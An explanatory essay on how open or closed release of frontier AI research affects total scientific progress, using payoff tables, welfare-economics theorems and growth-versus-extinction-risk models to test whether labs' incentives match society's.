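# Open or Closed: How Releasing Frontier AI Research Affects Total Scientific Progress, and When Labs' Interests Match Society's

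## What a release is and what the comparison requires

Frontier AI labs, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, are the organisations that train the most capable artificial intelligence models. They produce research as well as products, and each lab decides how much of its research outsiders may use. In an open release, a lab publishes methods, code, data or trained models so that outsiders can use some or all of the research. The choice matters for science because later work builds on earlier work. Publishing a training method can speed up everyone's work, including that of competitors, rather than only the work of the company that holds it.

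People disagree about whether a given release raises or lowers total scientific progress, and about whether a lab acting only in its own interest would make the releases that best serve society.

### What a lab can release

An AI model is a very large mathematical function, and the numbers that determine its behaviour are called weights, or parameters. A lab sets them by running training code over a large body of data, adjusting the weights until the outputs improve. A simpler program, the inference code, then uses the finished weights to answer users. The lab can share any of these pieces, or a paper that explains the method. Or it can keep them all and sell access through an application programming interface (API), which lets a customer's software send requests to the lab's computers. The Model Openness Framework, a classification scheme that *AI Systems as Digital Public Goods* (2026)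 summarises, divides the material into 17 components, from the model's architecture to the card documenting its data.

What outsiders can do with a model depends on which parts of it the lab releases. With the weights, they can run the model on their own machines and fine-tune it, which means training it further on their own examples. Leading models cost hundreds of millions of dollars to develop, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), so a group that downloads the weights gets a model it could never have afforded to develop. But outsiders can't reproduce the model from scratch without the training code and data, as *Beyond the Binary* (2026) points out. Many writers therefore prefer "open-weight" to "open-source" for a model whose trained parameters anyone can download, whether or not its maker publishes the rest.

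The *International AI Safety Report 2026* orders the release options in seven levels. The example in the bottom row comes from *Reimagining Open Source and Openness in AI* (2026).

| Level of access | What outsiders can do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Fully closed | Nothing directly | Flamingo (Google) |
| Hosted access | Use the model through one application | Midjourney v7 |
| API access | Build the model into their own software | Claude 4 (Anthropic) |
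| API access to fine-tuning | Adapt the model on the lab's computers | GPT-5 (OpenAI) |
| Open weights | Download, run and adapt the model | DeepSeek R1 |
| Weights, data and code, with restrictions | Study and rerun the training, within licence terms | BLOOM (BigScience) |
| Fully open | All of this without restrictions on use | OLMo (Ai2) |

Solaiman (2023) had proposed a similar six-level scale in *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*. One level is staged access, where a lab opens a model gradually.

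Real releases do not always fit on a ladder, because a lab can publish a detailed paper and keep the weights, or publish the weights and disclose almost nothing about the data. In *Untangling AI Openness*, Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma (2026) count eight components of an AI system, including computing power, system prompts (the standing instructions a model receives) and human labour, and give each its own spectrum from closed to open. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017), had already called openness "a vector with multiple dimensions that each admits of degrees". He noted that even the most open labs of the time could have gone further, for instance with always-on webcams in their meeting rooms. Any single score for openness therefore loses information, and two releases that both score one half may help quite different people.

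Availability also doesn't guarantee use. Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues (2025) calculate in *Beyond Release* that running even a reduced-precision version of Llama 3.1 405B, a large open-weight model from Meta, takes at least eight high-end Nvidia chips. At about $25,000 each, the chips alone cost $200,000 or more. A university group without that money may get little from the weights directly, whereas a rival lab with its own data centre can start at once. The outsiders best able to use a release are often the ones the releasing lab least wants to help.

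A lab that withholds its weights today can still publish them next year, but it cannot take them back once they are released. Even if hosting sites delete their copies, copies on private machines remain.

### Why knowledge is shared too little

Economists sort goods by two properties, which *Endogenous Technological Change* (Romer, 1990) made central to the theory of growth. A good is rival if one person's use of it prevents another's, and excludable if its owner can stop other people from using it. A computer chip is both rival and excludable, while a training algorithm is non-rival because a thousand labs can run it at once.

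In Romer's example, a firm spends 10,000 hours of engineering time designing a disk drive, then builds a factory and hires 100 workers. To double its output, it needs a second factory and another 100 workers, but it doesn't have to repeat the design work. Almost all the work of producing knowledge is done before its first use. Keeping an existing result secret therefore saves society almost nothing, unless the result is dangerous, and other researchers must either rediscover it or do without.

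Excludability, the ability to keep others from using something, depends on law and technology, and for research it is usually incomplete. A lab can keep much of its research private through secrecy and by offering its models through an API, but some still gets out through papers or staff who change employers. A spillover is a benefit from one lab's research that others receive without paying for it.

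Spillovers from research can be large. *Have R&D Spillovers Declined in the 21st Century?* (Lucking, Bloom and Van Reenen, 2019) studied listed American firms over three decades and separated two effects of one firm's research on other firms. Research helps firms that work on similar technology, because they learn from it, but hurts firms that sell similar products, because it takes customers from them. The paper distinguished these effects by measuring how much firms' patents overlapped in technical classes and how much their sales overlapped in industries. The learning effect was larger. By what the paper calls a rough calculation, an extra dollar of research returned 58% to society and 14% to the firm that paid for it. A firm that considers only its own return will therefore turn down many projects that would be worthwhile for society. These figures cover research spending across many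 industries, so they cannot give the value of publishing any particular AI result, but they do show how much private and social returns can differ.

A lab may lose sales if a rival uses its research, but not if a non-competitor does, which gives it a further reason for secrecy. *Knowledge spillovers and corporate investment in scientific research* (Arora, Belenzon and Sheer, 2020) studied 3,807 American firms between 1980 and 2015, using patents that cite a firm's scientific papers to trace who had used its science. Firms produced more papers when their own inventions drew on the research and fewer when rivals' inventions did. The paper does not claim to have shown causation. Its example is Xerox's Palo Alto laboratory, whose discoveries in the 1970s often ended up at companies such as Apple and Microsoft, although Xerox earned back its investment on inventions close to its main business,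 especially the laser printer.

Self-interest can also favour openness. Outsiders who use a lab's work may fix its bugs or extend it, and a reputation for openness helps with recruitment. *Why Open Source?* (Mladenovic, Courville and Gidel, 2026) includes both benefits in a game-theoretic model of the AI race. Bostrom adds that able researchers like to publish because publications advertise their skill to future employers. A company may also give one thing away to sell another. Nobel and colleagues interpret Meta's release of its Llama weights this way, since outside developers would build on Meta's designs and rivals who charged for access would face a free competitor.

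When a lab opens its research, the community gain is the progress the lab itself gains from outsiders, and the gain to others is the progress another lab gains from the release. A lab in a race counts the community gain as a benefit and the gain to others as a disadvantage, while society counts both as benefits if it cares about progress wherever it happens. The private-social gap is the difference between what the release is worth to society and what it is worth to the lab.

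### Two labs and a payoff table

What one lab gets from a release also depends on what the others do. Game theory is the study of such situations. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory* entry, rational players may produce an outcome that none of them intended.

This example uses invented numbers for two labs, A and B. If both stay closed, each gets a payoff of 10, which includes everything the lab cares about. A lab that opens gains 1 from outsiders' contributions and loses 2 because customers leave, a net loss of 1. Its release is worth 3 to the other lab. In each cell, A's payoff comes first.

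| | B stays closed | B opens |
|---|---|---|
| **A stays closed** | 10, 10 | 13, 9 |
| **A opens** | 9, 13 | 12, 12 |

If lab B stays closed, lab A gets 10 by staying closed and 9 by opening. If B opens, A gets 13 by staying closed and 12 by opening. A therefore does better closed whatever B does, and the same is true for B. Both stay closed, which is a Nash equilibrium because neither can improve its payoff by changing only its own choice. Both would prefer the bottom right cell, where each gets 12, but they don't reach it because each would rather stay closed while the other opens. Game theorists call this pattern the prisoner's dilemma.

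This result depends on the payoffs assumed. If the value of outsiders' contributions rises from 1 to 3, opening brings a lab a net gain of 1. A lab that opens alone now gets 11, and two open labs get 14 each. Opening is then the better choice whatever the other lab does, so the equilibrium also has the highest combined payoff, and the labs reach it without outside pressure. Whether real labs resemble the first case or the second depends largely on how much they gain from outsiders' contributions compared with how much they lose when their releases help others.

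### Three questions that are easy to confuse

Arguments about openness often conflate three questions: whether a release speeds up progress, whether faster progress is desirable, and whether the lab would choose to release without being prompted.

Bostrom answers the first two questions separately. In the short term, he expects openness to spread existing techniques faster and faster AI progress to do more good than harm. He is much less confident about the long term. If openness lets competitors catch up with the leader, labs may skip pauses for safety work because a lab that pauses may lose the race. Openness might then be worse for society even where it speeds progress. Misuse raises a similar doubt, because fine-tuning can strip the safeguards from an open-weight model. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that the added risk of successive releases can compound even when each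 looks acceptable alone.

The third question is how labs behave. Mladenovic and colleagues describe most earlier writing on open-source AI as prescribing what labs ought to do, and they set out to explain when and why labs would open. Answering one question doesn't answer the other, because labs may not do what they ought to. A lab may withhold a result that would speed up useful science, which policy could correct by encouraging release. It may also publish a dangerous model because publication suits its business, and policy would then have to discourage release.

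### One lab's release and a rule for all labs

People who ask whether openness helps progress may mean one lab opening its work while the rest carry on as before, or a law or norm that makes every lab more open. In the first payoff table, a lone release moves the labs from the top left cell to a neighbouring one, and the lab that opens loses 1. A binding rule moves them to the bottom right cell and each gains 2, so a lab can consistently support a rule and refuse to go first.

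A rule can also change how much research there is to share. Labs pay for research partly because they expect to profit from being the only ones who have it. Bostrom credits the economist Joseph Schumpeter with the idea that such profits hold back the use of existing knowledge but encourage the creation of more. Suppose both labs cut their spending under a compulsory-openness rule, and what each earns from its own research falls from 10 to 7. Even if sharing still adds 2, each ends with 9, less than under secrecy. But openness also makes research more efficient, because labs duplicate less work when there are no secrets and, in a fully open system, don't have to negotiate over other firms' patents. Bostrom concludes that there is no general answer to whether such a rule would speed up or slow down progress overall.

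He thinks a single lab's voluntary release is more likely to speed progress, since it leaves the legal protection of everyone else's research intact. But he cites a growth model by Gilles Saint-Paul in which, for some parameter values, a philanthropist who gives innovations away drives out so much commercial research that growth falls. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, describes how this could happen in AI. If customers switch from paid models to free ones, developers lose revenue and investment in expensive research becomes less attractive. The larger and more capable the free model, the less safe it is to assume that releasing it leaves other labs' research unchanged.

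### The order of the judgement

Judging a release requires a measure of welfare, because without one no outcome counts as best. Mladenovic and colleagues use total progress, the sum of every lab's level of scientific progress. An analyst then predicts what the labs will choose when each responds to the others, and finds the social best, the set of choices that scores highest on the measure. The gap between the predicted choices and the social best is the failure that a policy would have to correct.

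That comparison holds the amount of research fixed and treats publication as a single event, so it needs two corrections. The first accounts for changes in research effort when openness changes. The second accounts for timing, since a lab may withhold an intermediate result until it has reached the larger goal. After these corrections, it is clear which quantities need to be estimated from evidence, chiefly the community gain, the gain to others and the response of research effort. The choice of policy comes last because the same subsidy or disclosure rule can help or do harm depending on the size of these quantities.

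## Choosing a measure of total progress

To rank the possible outcomes of a release, an analyst needs a social welfare function, a rule that assigns higher numbers to outcomes that are better for society. Mladenovic and colleagues use total progress, which is the sum of the labs' positions, or levels of scientific progress. Their first reason is that game theorists commonly define social welfare as a sum of utilities, for which the paper cites Abram Bergson (1938) and John Harsanyi (1955). Their second is that the literature on AI governance widely stresses the importance of scientific progress. The two cited papers give total progress very little support, so the case for it depends mostly on the second reason.

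### Bergson's open welfare function

Bergson signed *A Reformulation of Certain Aspects of Welfare Economics* (1938) "A. Burk", according to the HET Website, a reference site on the history of economics. Economists already had a test for waste, which they owed to Vilfredo Pareto. An allocation of goods is Pareto-optimal if nobody can become better off without someone else becoming worse off. But a great many allocations pass this test, including some in which one person owns nearly everything, and the test cannot rank them. Bergson proposed ranking them with a function of the form

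W = W(x₁, x₂, …, xₙ)

where the x's stand for everything relevant to welfare, such as each person's consumption and hours of work. Whoever makes the judgement chooses the form of the function according to their own values.

The encyclopedia article *Welfare Economics* explains that when Bergson maximised this open-ended function within the limits of technology and resources, most of the conditions for a maximum were common to schools of thought that disagreed about the ideal distribution. For example, if one consumer would give two loaves for a bottle of wine and another would give a bottle for one loaf, a trade can make both better off, whichever of them one thinks deserves more.

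The choice of form matters when an outcome helps one party and hurts another. In the earlier payoff table, two labs each got 10 if both stayed closed and 12 if both opened, while a lab that opened alone got 9 and its rival 13. *GT-HARMBENCH* (Cobben, Huang and colleagues, 2026), a set of 1,535 scenarios for testing how AI models behave in strategic situations, defines three welfare functions that can rank these outcomes. The utilitarian function adds the payoffs. The Rawlsian function, named after the philosopher John Rawls, is the lowest payoff. The Nash function multiplies the players' gains over the worst payoff each could get, which is 9 for both labs here.

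| Outcome | Utilitarian | Rawlsian | Nash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both closed | 20 | 10 | 1 |
| One lab opens | 22 | 9 | 0 |
| Both open | 24 | 12 | 9 |

All three functions rank two open labs first. Release by only one lab is better than secrecy under the utilitarian sum but worse under the other two functions. Bergson's framework allows every column of this table, so citing Bergson cannot justify choosing the sum.

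### Harsanyi's weighted sum

Harsanyi did give a reason for adding. His theorem concerns choices under risk, where nobody knows the outcome but everyone accepts the same probabilities. Economists call a list of outcomes with their probabilities a lottery. Mongin and Pivato (2018), in *Social Evaluation under Risk and Uncertainty*, set out the theorem's assumptions:

1. Each person's preferences over lotteries satisfy the axioms of expected utility theory, which John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern developed in the 1940s.
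2. The preferences of a social observer, meaning whoever ranks outcomes on society's behalf, satisfy the same axioms.
3. The observer respects unanimity. If everyone is indifferent between two lotteries, so is the observer, and if someone prefers one of them while nobody prefers the other, the observer prefers it too. This is the Pareto principle.

The axioms are requirements of consistency. One of them, for example, is that someone who prefers one lottery to another still prefers it when both also carry the same chance of some third outcome. People who satisfy the axioms choose as if they attached a number, their utility, to each outcome and picked the lottery with the highest average. It follows from the three assumptions that for every lottery p,

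W(p) = a₁U₁(p) + a₂U₂(p) + … + aₙUₙ(p) + b

Here W is the observer's utility, Uᵢ is the utility of person i, the weights a₁ to aₙ are positive and b is a constant.

None of the assumptions refers to addition, so the plus signs need explaining. *Harsanyi's Utilitarian Theorems without Tears* (Gustafsson and Kowalczyk, 2025) gives a proof about Ann, who likes apples, and Bob, who likes strawberries. Each person's utility runs from 0 for their worst outcome to 1 for their best. The observer's utility runs from 0, when both get their worst, to 1, when both get their best. The proof then compares two coin tosses.

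| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| **Toss one** | Ann gets an apple and Bob a strawberry | Both get their worst outcome |
| **Toss two** | Ann gets an apple and Bob his worst outcome | Ann gets her worst outcome and Bob a strawberry |

In either toss, Ann has a 50% chance of an apple and Bob has a 50% chance of a strawberry. Neither cares which toss takes place, so by the Pareto principle the observer doesn't either. The two tosses therefore have the same average utility for the observer. Since the outcome where both get their worst has zero utility, the observer's utility from both people getting their fruit equals the utility from only Ann getting hers plus the utility from only Bob getting his.

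When only Ann's outcome varies, the observer must rank lotteries as Ann does, so her part of the sum equals her utility times a constant, her weight. If Ann's utility for an apple is 0.6, Bob's for a strawberry is 0.4, and each has a weight of 0.5, the observer's utility when Ann gets an apple and Bob gets a strawberry is 0.3 + 0.2 = 0.5.

The theorem doesn't make the weights equal, which is why Weymark (1991), in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi–Sen debate on utilitarianism*, calls the resulting rules "weighted utilitarian". Gustafsson and Kowalczyk reach an unweighted sum by adding a principle of impartiality, under which two outcomes are equally good if they differ only in who has which level of well-being. That principle makes sense only if one person's well-being can be compared with another's.

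The assumption of shared probabilities is harder to accept for AI. People who argue about releasing a powerful model often disagree about both the chance that someone will misuse it and the value of faster science. Mongin and Pivato explain that if two people differ both in what they want and in how likely they think events are, but agree on the ranking of at least one pair of prospects, no observer can satisfy both the axioms and the Pareto principle. An analyst can still add up utilities by applying one set of probabilities to everyone, but must then sometimes overrule a choice on which everyone agrees.

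### What the utility numbers measure

In the best-known objection, the economist Amartya Sen and Weymark accept the mathematics but argue that the utilities in the theorem may not measure what utilitarians want to add up. Utilitarians want to add up how well off people are, whereas these utilities describe how people choose between lotteries. In an example from Gustafsson and Kowalczyk, a person's utility is the square root of their well-being. If two people have five units of well-being each, their utilities add up to about 4.5. If one has ten units and the other none, the sum is about 3.2. Total well-being is ten in both cases, so a utilitarian would be indifferent, but the equal split has the higher sum of utilities. People with this utility function are cautious about gambling with their own well-being, and adding up their utilities turns that caution into a social preference for equality.

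Sen objects that Harsanyi has "no independent concept of individual utilities" that could add up to social welfare. In *The Utilitarian Relevance of the Aggregation Theorem*, Fleurbaey and Mongin (2015) quote this remark and distinguish it from Weymark's point that the sum may owe its simple form to a convenient choice of scale. For example, if someone's utilities are all positive, cubing them leaves the order of that person's preferences unchanged, but the social formula is then no longer a plain weighted sum.

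One reply is that well-being never had a fixed scale for Harsanyi to get wrong. Greaves argues in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism* that the early utilitarians spoke of amounts of happiness without specifying which of several possible scales they meant. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk borrow her example of calling one box "twice the size" of another, which has no exact meaning until someone chooses between side length and volume. On this view, Harsanyi made a vague doctrine precise, and his critics are disputing only how a word is used. Greaves concedes that this yields only the weighted version of utilitarianism.

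Fleurbaey and Mongin instead give Sen the independent concept of well-being he asked for. They start with a classical utilitarian who ranks riskless outcomes by total well-being, and they assume that this ranking extends to lotteries in a way that meets Harsanyi's conditions. Under some technical assumptions, they prove that well-being and the utilities in the theorem must lie on the same scale, apart from the choice of unit and zero point. This rules out the square-root case, because a utilitarian observer of such people could not satisfy the conditions. The reply is therefore only as strong as the claim that utilitarians should accept those conditions for lotteries. Someone who thinks the Pareto principle should apply only to final outcomes can reject that claim.

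The dispute is still open. John Broome and Mathias Risse also defended Harsanyi, using the theory of measurement. In *Measurement Theory and the Foundations of Utilitarianism*, Weymark (2005) grants that they identified a feature of expected utility theory that he and Sen had overlooked, but he doesn't think this feature gives a compelling moral reason to treat the scale as a measure of welfare. Mongin and Pivato point out that Sen's argument shows only that the numbers *might* fail to measure welfare, not that they do.

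Both sides agree that Harsanyi was adding people's utilities and including everyone, which matters more for comparing AI labs than where they disagree. The essay *Harsanyi’s simple “proof” of utilitarianism* quotes a passage in which he equates welfare with the average of "the utilities of all individuals in the society".

### Positions are not payoffs

In the model by Mladenovic and colleagues, each lab has a position μ and a payoff u, and they call the payoff the lab's utility. Because they treat the race as one in which the winner takes all, a lab cares about its lead and not about its position as such:

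uᵢ = μᵢ − (the highest position among the other labs)

They cite a tradition of summing utilities, but their measure of social welfare is the sum of the μ's, which are not utilities. Cobben and colleagues, who also cite Harsanyi, do add the players' own payoffs.

With two labs, A's payoff is μ_A − μ_B and B's is μ_B − μ_A. These always add up to zero, so the sum of payoffs ranks all outcomes equally. Weighting the payoffs unequally doesn't help, because the weighted sum is then a multiple of the gap between the labs, and society would only want the lab with the larger weight to be further ahead.

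With more labs, the leader's payoff is its lead over the lab in second place. Every other lab's payoff is minus its distance behind the leader. The payoffs of the top two labs cancel, which leaves

sum of payoffs = −(total distance of the third-ranked and lower labs behind the leader)

Suppose four labs are at positions 10, 8, 5 and 1. Their payoffs are 2, −2, −5 and −9. The sum is −14, because the first two payoffs cancel and the two lowest labs are 5 and 9 behind the leader. If the leader lost some of its research and fell to 8, the sum would rise to −10, even though total progress would drop from 24 to 22. The sum reaches its maximum of zero when all the labs are level, whether at 1 or at 100.

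Mladenovic and colleagues therefore had good reason not to add up payoffs. But Harsanyi's theorem cannot support the measure they chose instead, at least when the labs are the only members of society. Suppose two labs at 10 and 8 both advance by 100. Their payoffs stay at 2 and −2, so both labs are indifferent. By the Pareto principle, which Harsanyi assumes, the observer must be indifferent too, yet total progress rises from 18 to 218. No other way of combining the payoffs would reflect this rise, because the payoffs are the same before and after it.

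Most people would call that advance an improvement if it led to better medicines or cheaper energy, because it would help patients and customers. Neither the sum of positions nor the sum of payoffs includes these people. Total progress can still serve as a welfare function in Bergson's sense, since anyone may judge that progress is what matters. The case for using it then rests on the value of progress to people outside the labs.

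### When total progress would track people's welfare

An analyst might keep people's welfare as the goal and use total progress as a stand-in for it. This works if the weighted sum of everyone's utilities rises whenever total progress rises, and stays the same whenever total progress does. This condition is much stronger than the claim that people generally gain from scientific progress.

Total progress reflects how much people benefit only if three conditions hold. First, people must be equally well off whichever lab holds the progress. Two labs at 8 and 8 have the same total as two labs at 16 and 0, so an even race would have to be as good for people as a monopoly. Second, a result that a second lab learns from the first must be worth as much to people as a new discovery, because each adds one unit to the total. Third, a release must not affect people in other ways that could outweigh the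 change in progress, such as by raising prices or making weapons easier to build.

For total progress to track welfare under risk, each extra unit of progress must also be worth as much as the last. Suppose a cautious policy gives a total of 16 for certain, while a bolder one gives 6 or 28 with equal chances, an average of 17. The bolder policy yields more progress on average. But if people's combined welfare grows with the square root of progress, because early advances meet the most urgent needs, welfare is 4 under the cautious policy and averages about 3.9 under the bolder one.

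Adding positions also requires a common unit. Mladenovic and colleagues cite benchmarks as evidence that progress is measurable, including Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard of AI models. But a leaderboard can show which lab is ahead without showing how many units of progress separate two labs. Suppose two labs score 9 and 1 in one outcome and 5 and 4 in another. The totals are 10 and 9, so the first outcome is better. If another benchmark reported the square roots of these scores, it would rank the labs in the same order, but the totals would be 4 and about 4.2, making the second outcome better. Sen and Weymark's worry about the scale of utility therefore applies to the scale of progress, and adding benchmark scores that cannot go above 100% is especially doubtful.

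### Three counts of the same ten results

In a simple example, we can avoid the difficulty with units by counting results. Lab A knows ten results, and lab B knows six of them. A then shares everything it knows, and nobody discovers anything new.

| Measure | Before | After | Question it suits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of positions | 16 | 20 | How widely can labs use what is known? |
| Best position | 10 | 10 | How advanced is the leading lab? |
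| Distinct results | 10 | 10 | How much do the labs know between them? |

In the model's terms, the community gain is zero and the gain to others is 4. A's payoff falls from 4 to 0, while B's rises from −4 to 0. The sum of positions rises by a quarter, although no result is new to science, because the sum counts each result once for every lab that knows it. The release leaves the number of distinct results at ten but raises the number of repetitions from six to ten.

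It is useful for both labs to know the same result, because B's customers benefit only from results that B knows. The sum is therefore the measure to use for whether a release puts existing knowledge to wider use. But it doesn't separate wider use from discovery. Suppose A's release also leads outsiders to find an eleventh result, which both labs learn. The sum goes from 16 to 22, while the best position and the number of distinct results each go from 10 to 11. Four of the six extra units come from B catching up, and the other two are the new discovery, counted once for each lab.

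The sum also depends on which groups count as separate labs. If A splits into two companies that both keep its ten results, the sum rises by ten without any new research. If A and B merge after sharing, the sum falls from 20 to 10. If a thousand university groups learn A's results, the sum changes only if the analyst counts those groups as labs. Comparisons of total progress are therefore meaningful only for a fixed list of labs.

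The best position and the number of distinct results are equal in the original example because B knows nothing that A doesn't. They differ when each lab has results the other lacks. Suppose B's six results are four of A's and two of its own, so that there are twelve distinct results and the best position is 10. When A shares everything, B reaches 12 and overtakes A. The best position rises by two, although the number of distinct results stays at twelve, because B can now combine findings that were split between the labs. The best position is the relevant measure for a patient whose treatment depends on such a combination, or for a regulator worried about the most dangerous system anyone could build.

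A science funder who wants to know whether openness produces discoveries needs to count distinct results both on the day of the release and some time afterward. The release itself adds no distinct results, but it can raise the count later if B spends the following year looking for an eleventh result instead of rediscovering the four it was missing.

All three measures would also give the same figures if A had licensed its ten results privately to B and published nothing. To distinguish that deal from an open release, an analyst has to count the results that people outside both labs can use. If all ten were previously secret, that count stays at zero under the licence and rises to ten with publication.

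## Testing whether scientific progress can stand for social welfare

No measure of scientific progress can guide policy unless more progress usually leaves people better off. Mladenovic and colleagues rely on the AI governance literature to support this link, but they cite only one work from it. That work, Dafoe's *AI Governance* (2018), sets out questions for researchers studying how humanity should manage the arrival of advanced AI.

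### What Dafoe's research agenda says about progress

Dafoe is enthusiastic about what AI could do for medicine, energy, education and science. But he explains in the preface that he focuses on extreme risks rather than opportunities, partly because markets are less likely to deal with such risks on their own. The agenda describes four sources of catastrophe: lasting totalitarian rule, war between great powers, superhuman systems whose goals differ from ours, and competition that gradually forces everyone to give up what they value.

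Dafoe lists eleven things that good policy should aim for in a world with superintelligent AI, which include "expeditious progress", AI safety, universal benefit and wisdom. Progress is not one of the two broader principles that Dafoe then uses to summarise what matters most at present. Those are security and autonomy, which Dafoe thinks conflict.

The list comes from Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn's *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI* (2020), which Dafoe cites in an earlier version. They want technology to reach its full potential eventually, and would also like this to happen soon enough for people now alive to enjoy some of it. They say the weight each wish deserves depends on a person's values. They put avoiding both AI-induced destruction and global coordination failures under the same heading as technological opportunity, so even their case for progress has two conditions.

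On openness, Dafoe leans the opposite way from how Mladenovic and colleagues use his agenda. If a race is likely, and a close race is more dangerous than one with a clear leader, then leading developers should arguably stop their capabilities from spreading to others. Total progress counts that spread as a benefit, because it includes others' gains. But Dafoe leaves open whether races are more dangerous when the leader's margin is small, and he points to an economic model in which competition is fiercest when the racers are far apart.

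So the citation supports the claim that progress is one of the things good AI policy should promote, but it doesn't support measuring welfare by progress alone. A better argument for doing that would start from what research has done for people so far.

### The return on research so far

Benjamin Jones and Lawrence Summers (2020) estimated that return in *A Calculation of the Social Returns to Innovation*. Tracing the spillovers of individual inventions is hard, so they looked at the whole economy. Suppose a country stopped all research for a year. It would save what it spends on research, and in exchange its income would be lower by one year's growth, in that year and in every later year. If growth is 1.8% a year, research costs 2.7% of national income and future income is discounted at 5% a year, the calculation is

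benefit per dollar = (0.018 ÷ 0.05) ÷ 0.027 ≈ 13

If research causes all growth in income per person and the growth arrives at once, a dollar of research returns about $13 to society. Jones and Summers also lowered the estimate to account for slow diffusion and the investment in equipment that new ideas often need, and raised it to account for health benefits that national income leaves out. Even their cautious estimates put the benefits at several times the cost.

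The method usefully nets out business that one firm takes from another, since that doesn't raise national income. But it gives an average over all research, and an analyst judging one release needs to know what that release adds. A training trick that saves a lab a week of computing may be worth far less than the average, and a new method for predicting how proteins fold may be worth far more.

Bostrom makes a similar argument from history about AI in the near term. Automation has hurt some workers before, and industrialisation imposed heavy burdens on many people at first, yet living standards rose enormously over time. Someone who expects ordinary AI progress to do net harm through lost jobs would seem to need to explain how it differs from earlier automation, or else accept that perhaps most current technology is harmful. He adds that better automated driving could eventually save many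 of the 1.2 million people who die on the roads each year. The argument is strong for progress of the kind we have already seen, but much weaker for technology that could end growth altogether, because no past growth rate includes such an event.

### Growth against the risk of extinction

Charles Jones (2024), in *The AI Dilemma*, asks how much of that risk would be worth taking for faster growth. In the simplest version of his model, society uses AI for T years and then stops. While it does, consumption grows at a rate g, and each year brings a probability δ that everyone dies. Expected welfare is

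e^(−δT) × u(c₀e^(gT))

The first factor is the chance of surviving T years. The second is the utility of the consumption that people have reached by then, starting from c₀. One more year of AI is worthwhile as long as

g > δ × v

where v is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. Jones sets v at about 6 for today's incomes. With growth of 10% and a 1% annual risk, society should start, because 10% is more than 6%. At a 2% annual risk it should never start, because 10% is less than 12%.

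As people grow richer, a further rise in consumption matters less to them and staying alive matters more, so v increases and at some point they should stop. When that happens depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value, which economists describe with a number γ. At γ = 1, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of utility. At higher values the utility from consumption has a ceiling. With 10% growth and a 1% annual risk, the model gives these results:

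| γ | Years of using AI | Final consumption, as a multiple of today's | Chance of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 55 | 33% |
| 2 | 4.5 | 1.6 | 4% |
| 3 | 2.4 | 1.3 | 2% |

The growth and risk figures are illustrations, not forecasts. The same progress and the same danger can justify forty years of AI or less than three, depending on a fact about human preferences that total progress doesn't measure. Jones also finds that people should accept much greater risks if AI lengthens lives, since an extra year of life doesn't lose its value the way an extra purchase does. So if a release adds ten units of progress, we would also want to know whether they go into cheaper goods or into cures.

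Matt Clancy (2023) put forecasts into a model of this kind in *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risks*. He worried that new biological knowledge might let someone engineer a pandemic worse than any natural one. His model compares a world in which science continues with one in which it pauses for a year. If science continues, higher incomes and better health come sooner, but dangerous capabilities also arrive sooner.

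Clancy estimated the dangers using a 2022 forecasting tournament that included subject experts and superforecasters, people with an excellent record in earlier forecasting contests. The median superforecaster put the chance that an engineered pathogen would cause human extinction by 2100 at 0.01%, while the median expert put it at 1%. Clancy finds that the returns to science remain strongly positive if one counts only the expected damage from deadlier pandemics and leaves out the end of civilisation. If that risk is included, whether the returns are positive depends on which group's forecasts one believes and how much one values the distant future.

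His result is reassuring for most research, which could not plausibly cause extinction, but less so for frontier AI. Dafoe cites a survey in which most AI researchers gave at least a 5% chance that superhuman AI would turn out extremely badly. Those answers are from 2016 and the respondents had no record as forecasters, but a risk of that size is too large to ignore.

Bostrom notes that delaying superintelligent AI could also be risky, because such an AI might protect humanity against other dangers, such as engineered pathogens and nuclear war. This argument for speed holds only if the AI would reduce those dangers and people can control it when it arrives.

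### People now alive and future generations

Clancy's analysis depends on the distant future, which illustrates Bostrom's distinction between analysts who care mainly about people who exist today and those who count all generations equally.

Almost 1% of the world's population dies each year. If advanced AI would greatly extend and improve life, each year of delay would deny those people its benefits. Someone who counts only people now alive, and who thinks most of the value in their lives would come after AI arrives, should accept up to about one percentage point of extra extinction risk to have it a year earlier. Bostrom and colleagues add that a person who cares a great deal about their own or their family's survival may decide based on whether AI would arrive in time to save them.

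Now suppose that humanity could last for a million equally good years after advanced AI arrives. A year's delay costs one millionth of that, while extinction costs all of it. Someone who counts every generation equally should then refuse to speed things up by a year if doing so adds more than 0.0001 percentage points to the risk. The acceptable risk is about ten thousand times smaller than for the first person, although both agree about the facts. (The million years is an invented figure, but any very long future gives a similar contrast.)

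Bostrom doesn't think the effect of openness on speed matters much in the long run, because a little more openness would change the pace only modestly. He gives more weight to the danger that a close race leaves labs no time for safety work. A close race also discourages safety methods that reduce performance, since a developer whose safety method makes its system a hundred times slower needs a large lead to stay ahead. If we measured social welfare by total scientific progress, we would count a narrower lead purely as a gain.

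### The order of discoveries

A sum also leaves out the order of discoveries. Suppose ten units of progress in AI capabilities arrive this year and ten units of progress in controlling AI arrive next year. Reversing the order gives the same two-year total, but when capabilities come first, people spend a year with systems they can't control. In a 2002 paper on existential risks, Bostrom coined the term "differential technological development" for the policy of slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up those that protect against them. A society that follows this policy might prefer less total progress in a given year.

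Scientific progress won't necessarily happen in the order that is best for society. In *Preparing for Launch*, Fist, Burga and Hwang are enthusiastic about AI progress and expect it to help with drug discovery and new materials, but they deny that technology "delivers solutions to the most important problems first". What gets built early depends on how easy and profitable it is.

Openness could put capabilities further ahead of safety even if it speeds up both. Bostrom argues that safety researchers already publish most of their work, so a general move towards openness would help them less than it would help everyone else. But outsiders may be especially useful for safety. A team can measure how well its system performs, but it can more easily fool itself about whether the system is safe, and outside critics can correct such mistakes. His paper leaves open the empirical question of which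 effect is larger.

Research is usually hard to steer because nobody knows in advance what a discovery will be used for. As Bostrom says, much basic AI research seeks methods that work across a wide range of tasks, and such methods are not clearly protective or dangerous. Differential development therefore offers clear guidance on finished safety tools and, say, code for autonomous weapons, but little on a better optimiser for training neural networks.

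### Progress that nobody uses or understands
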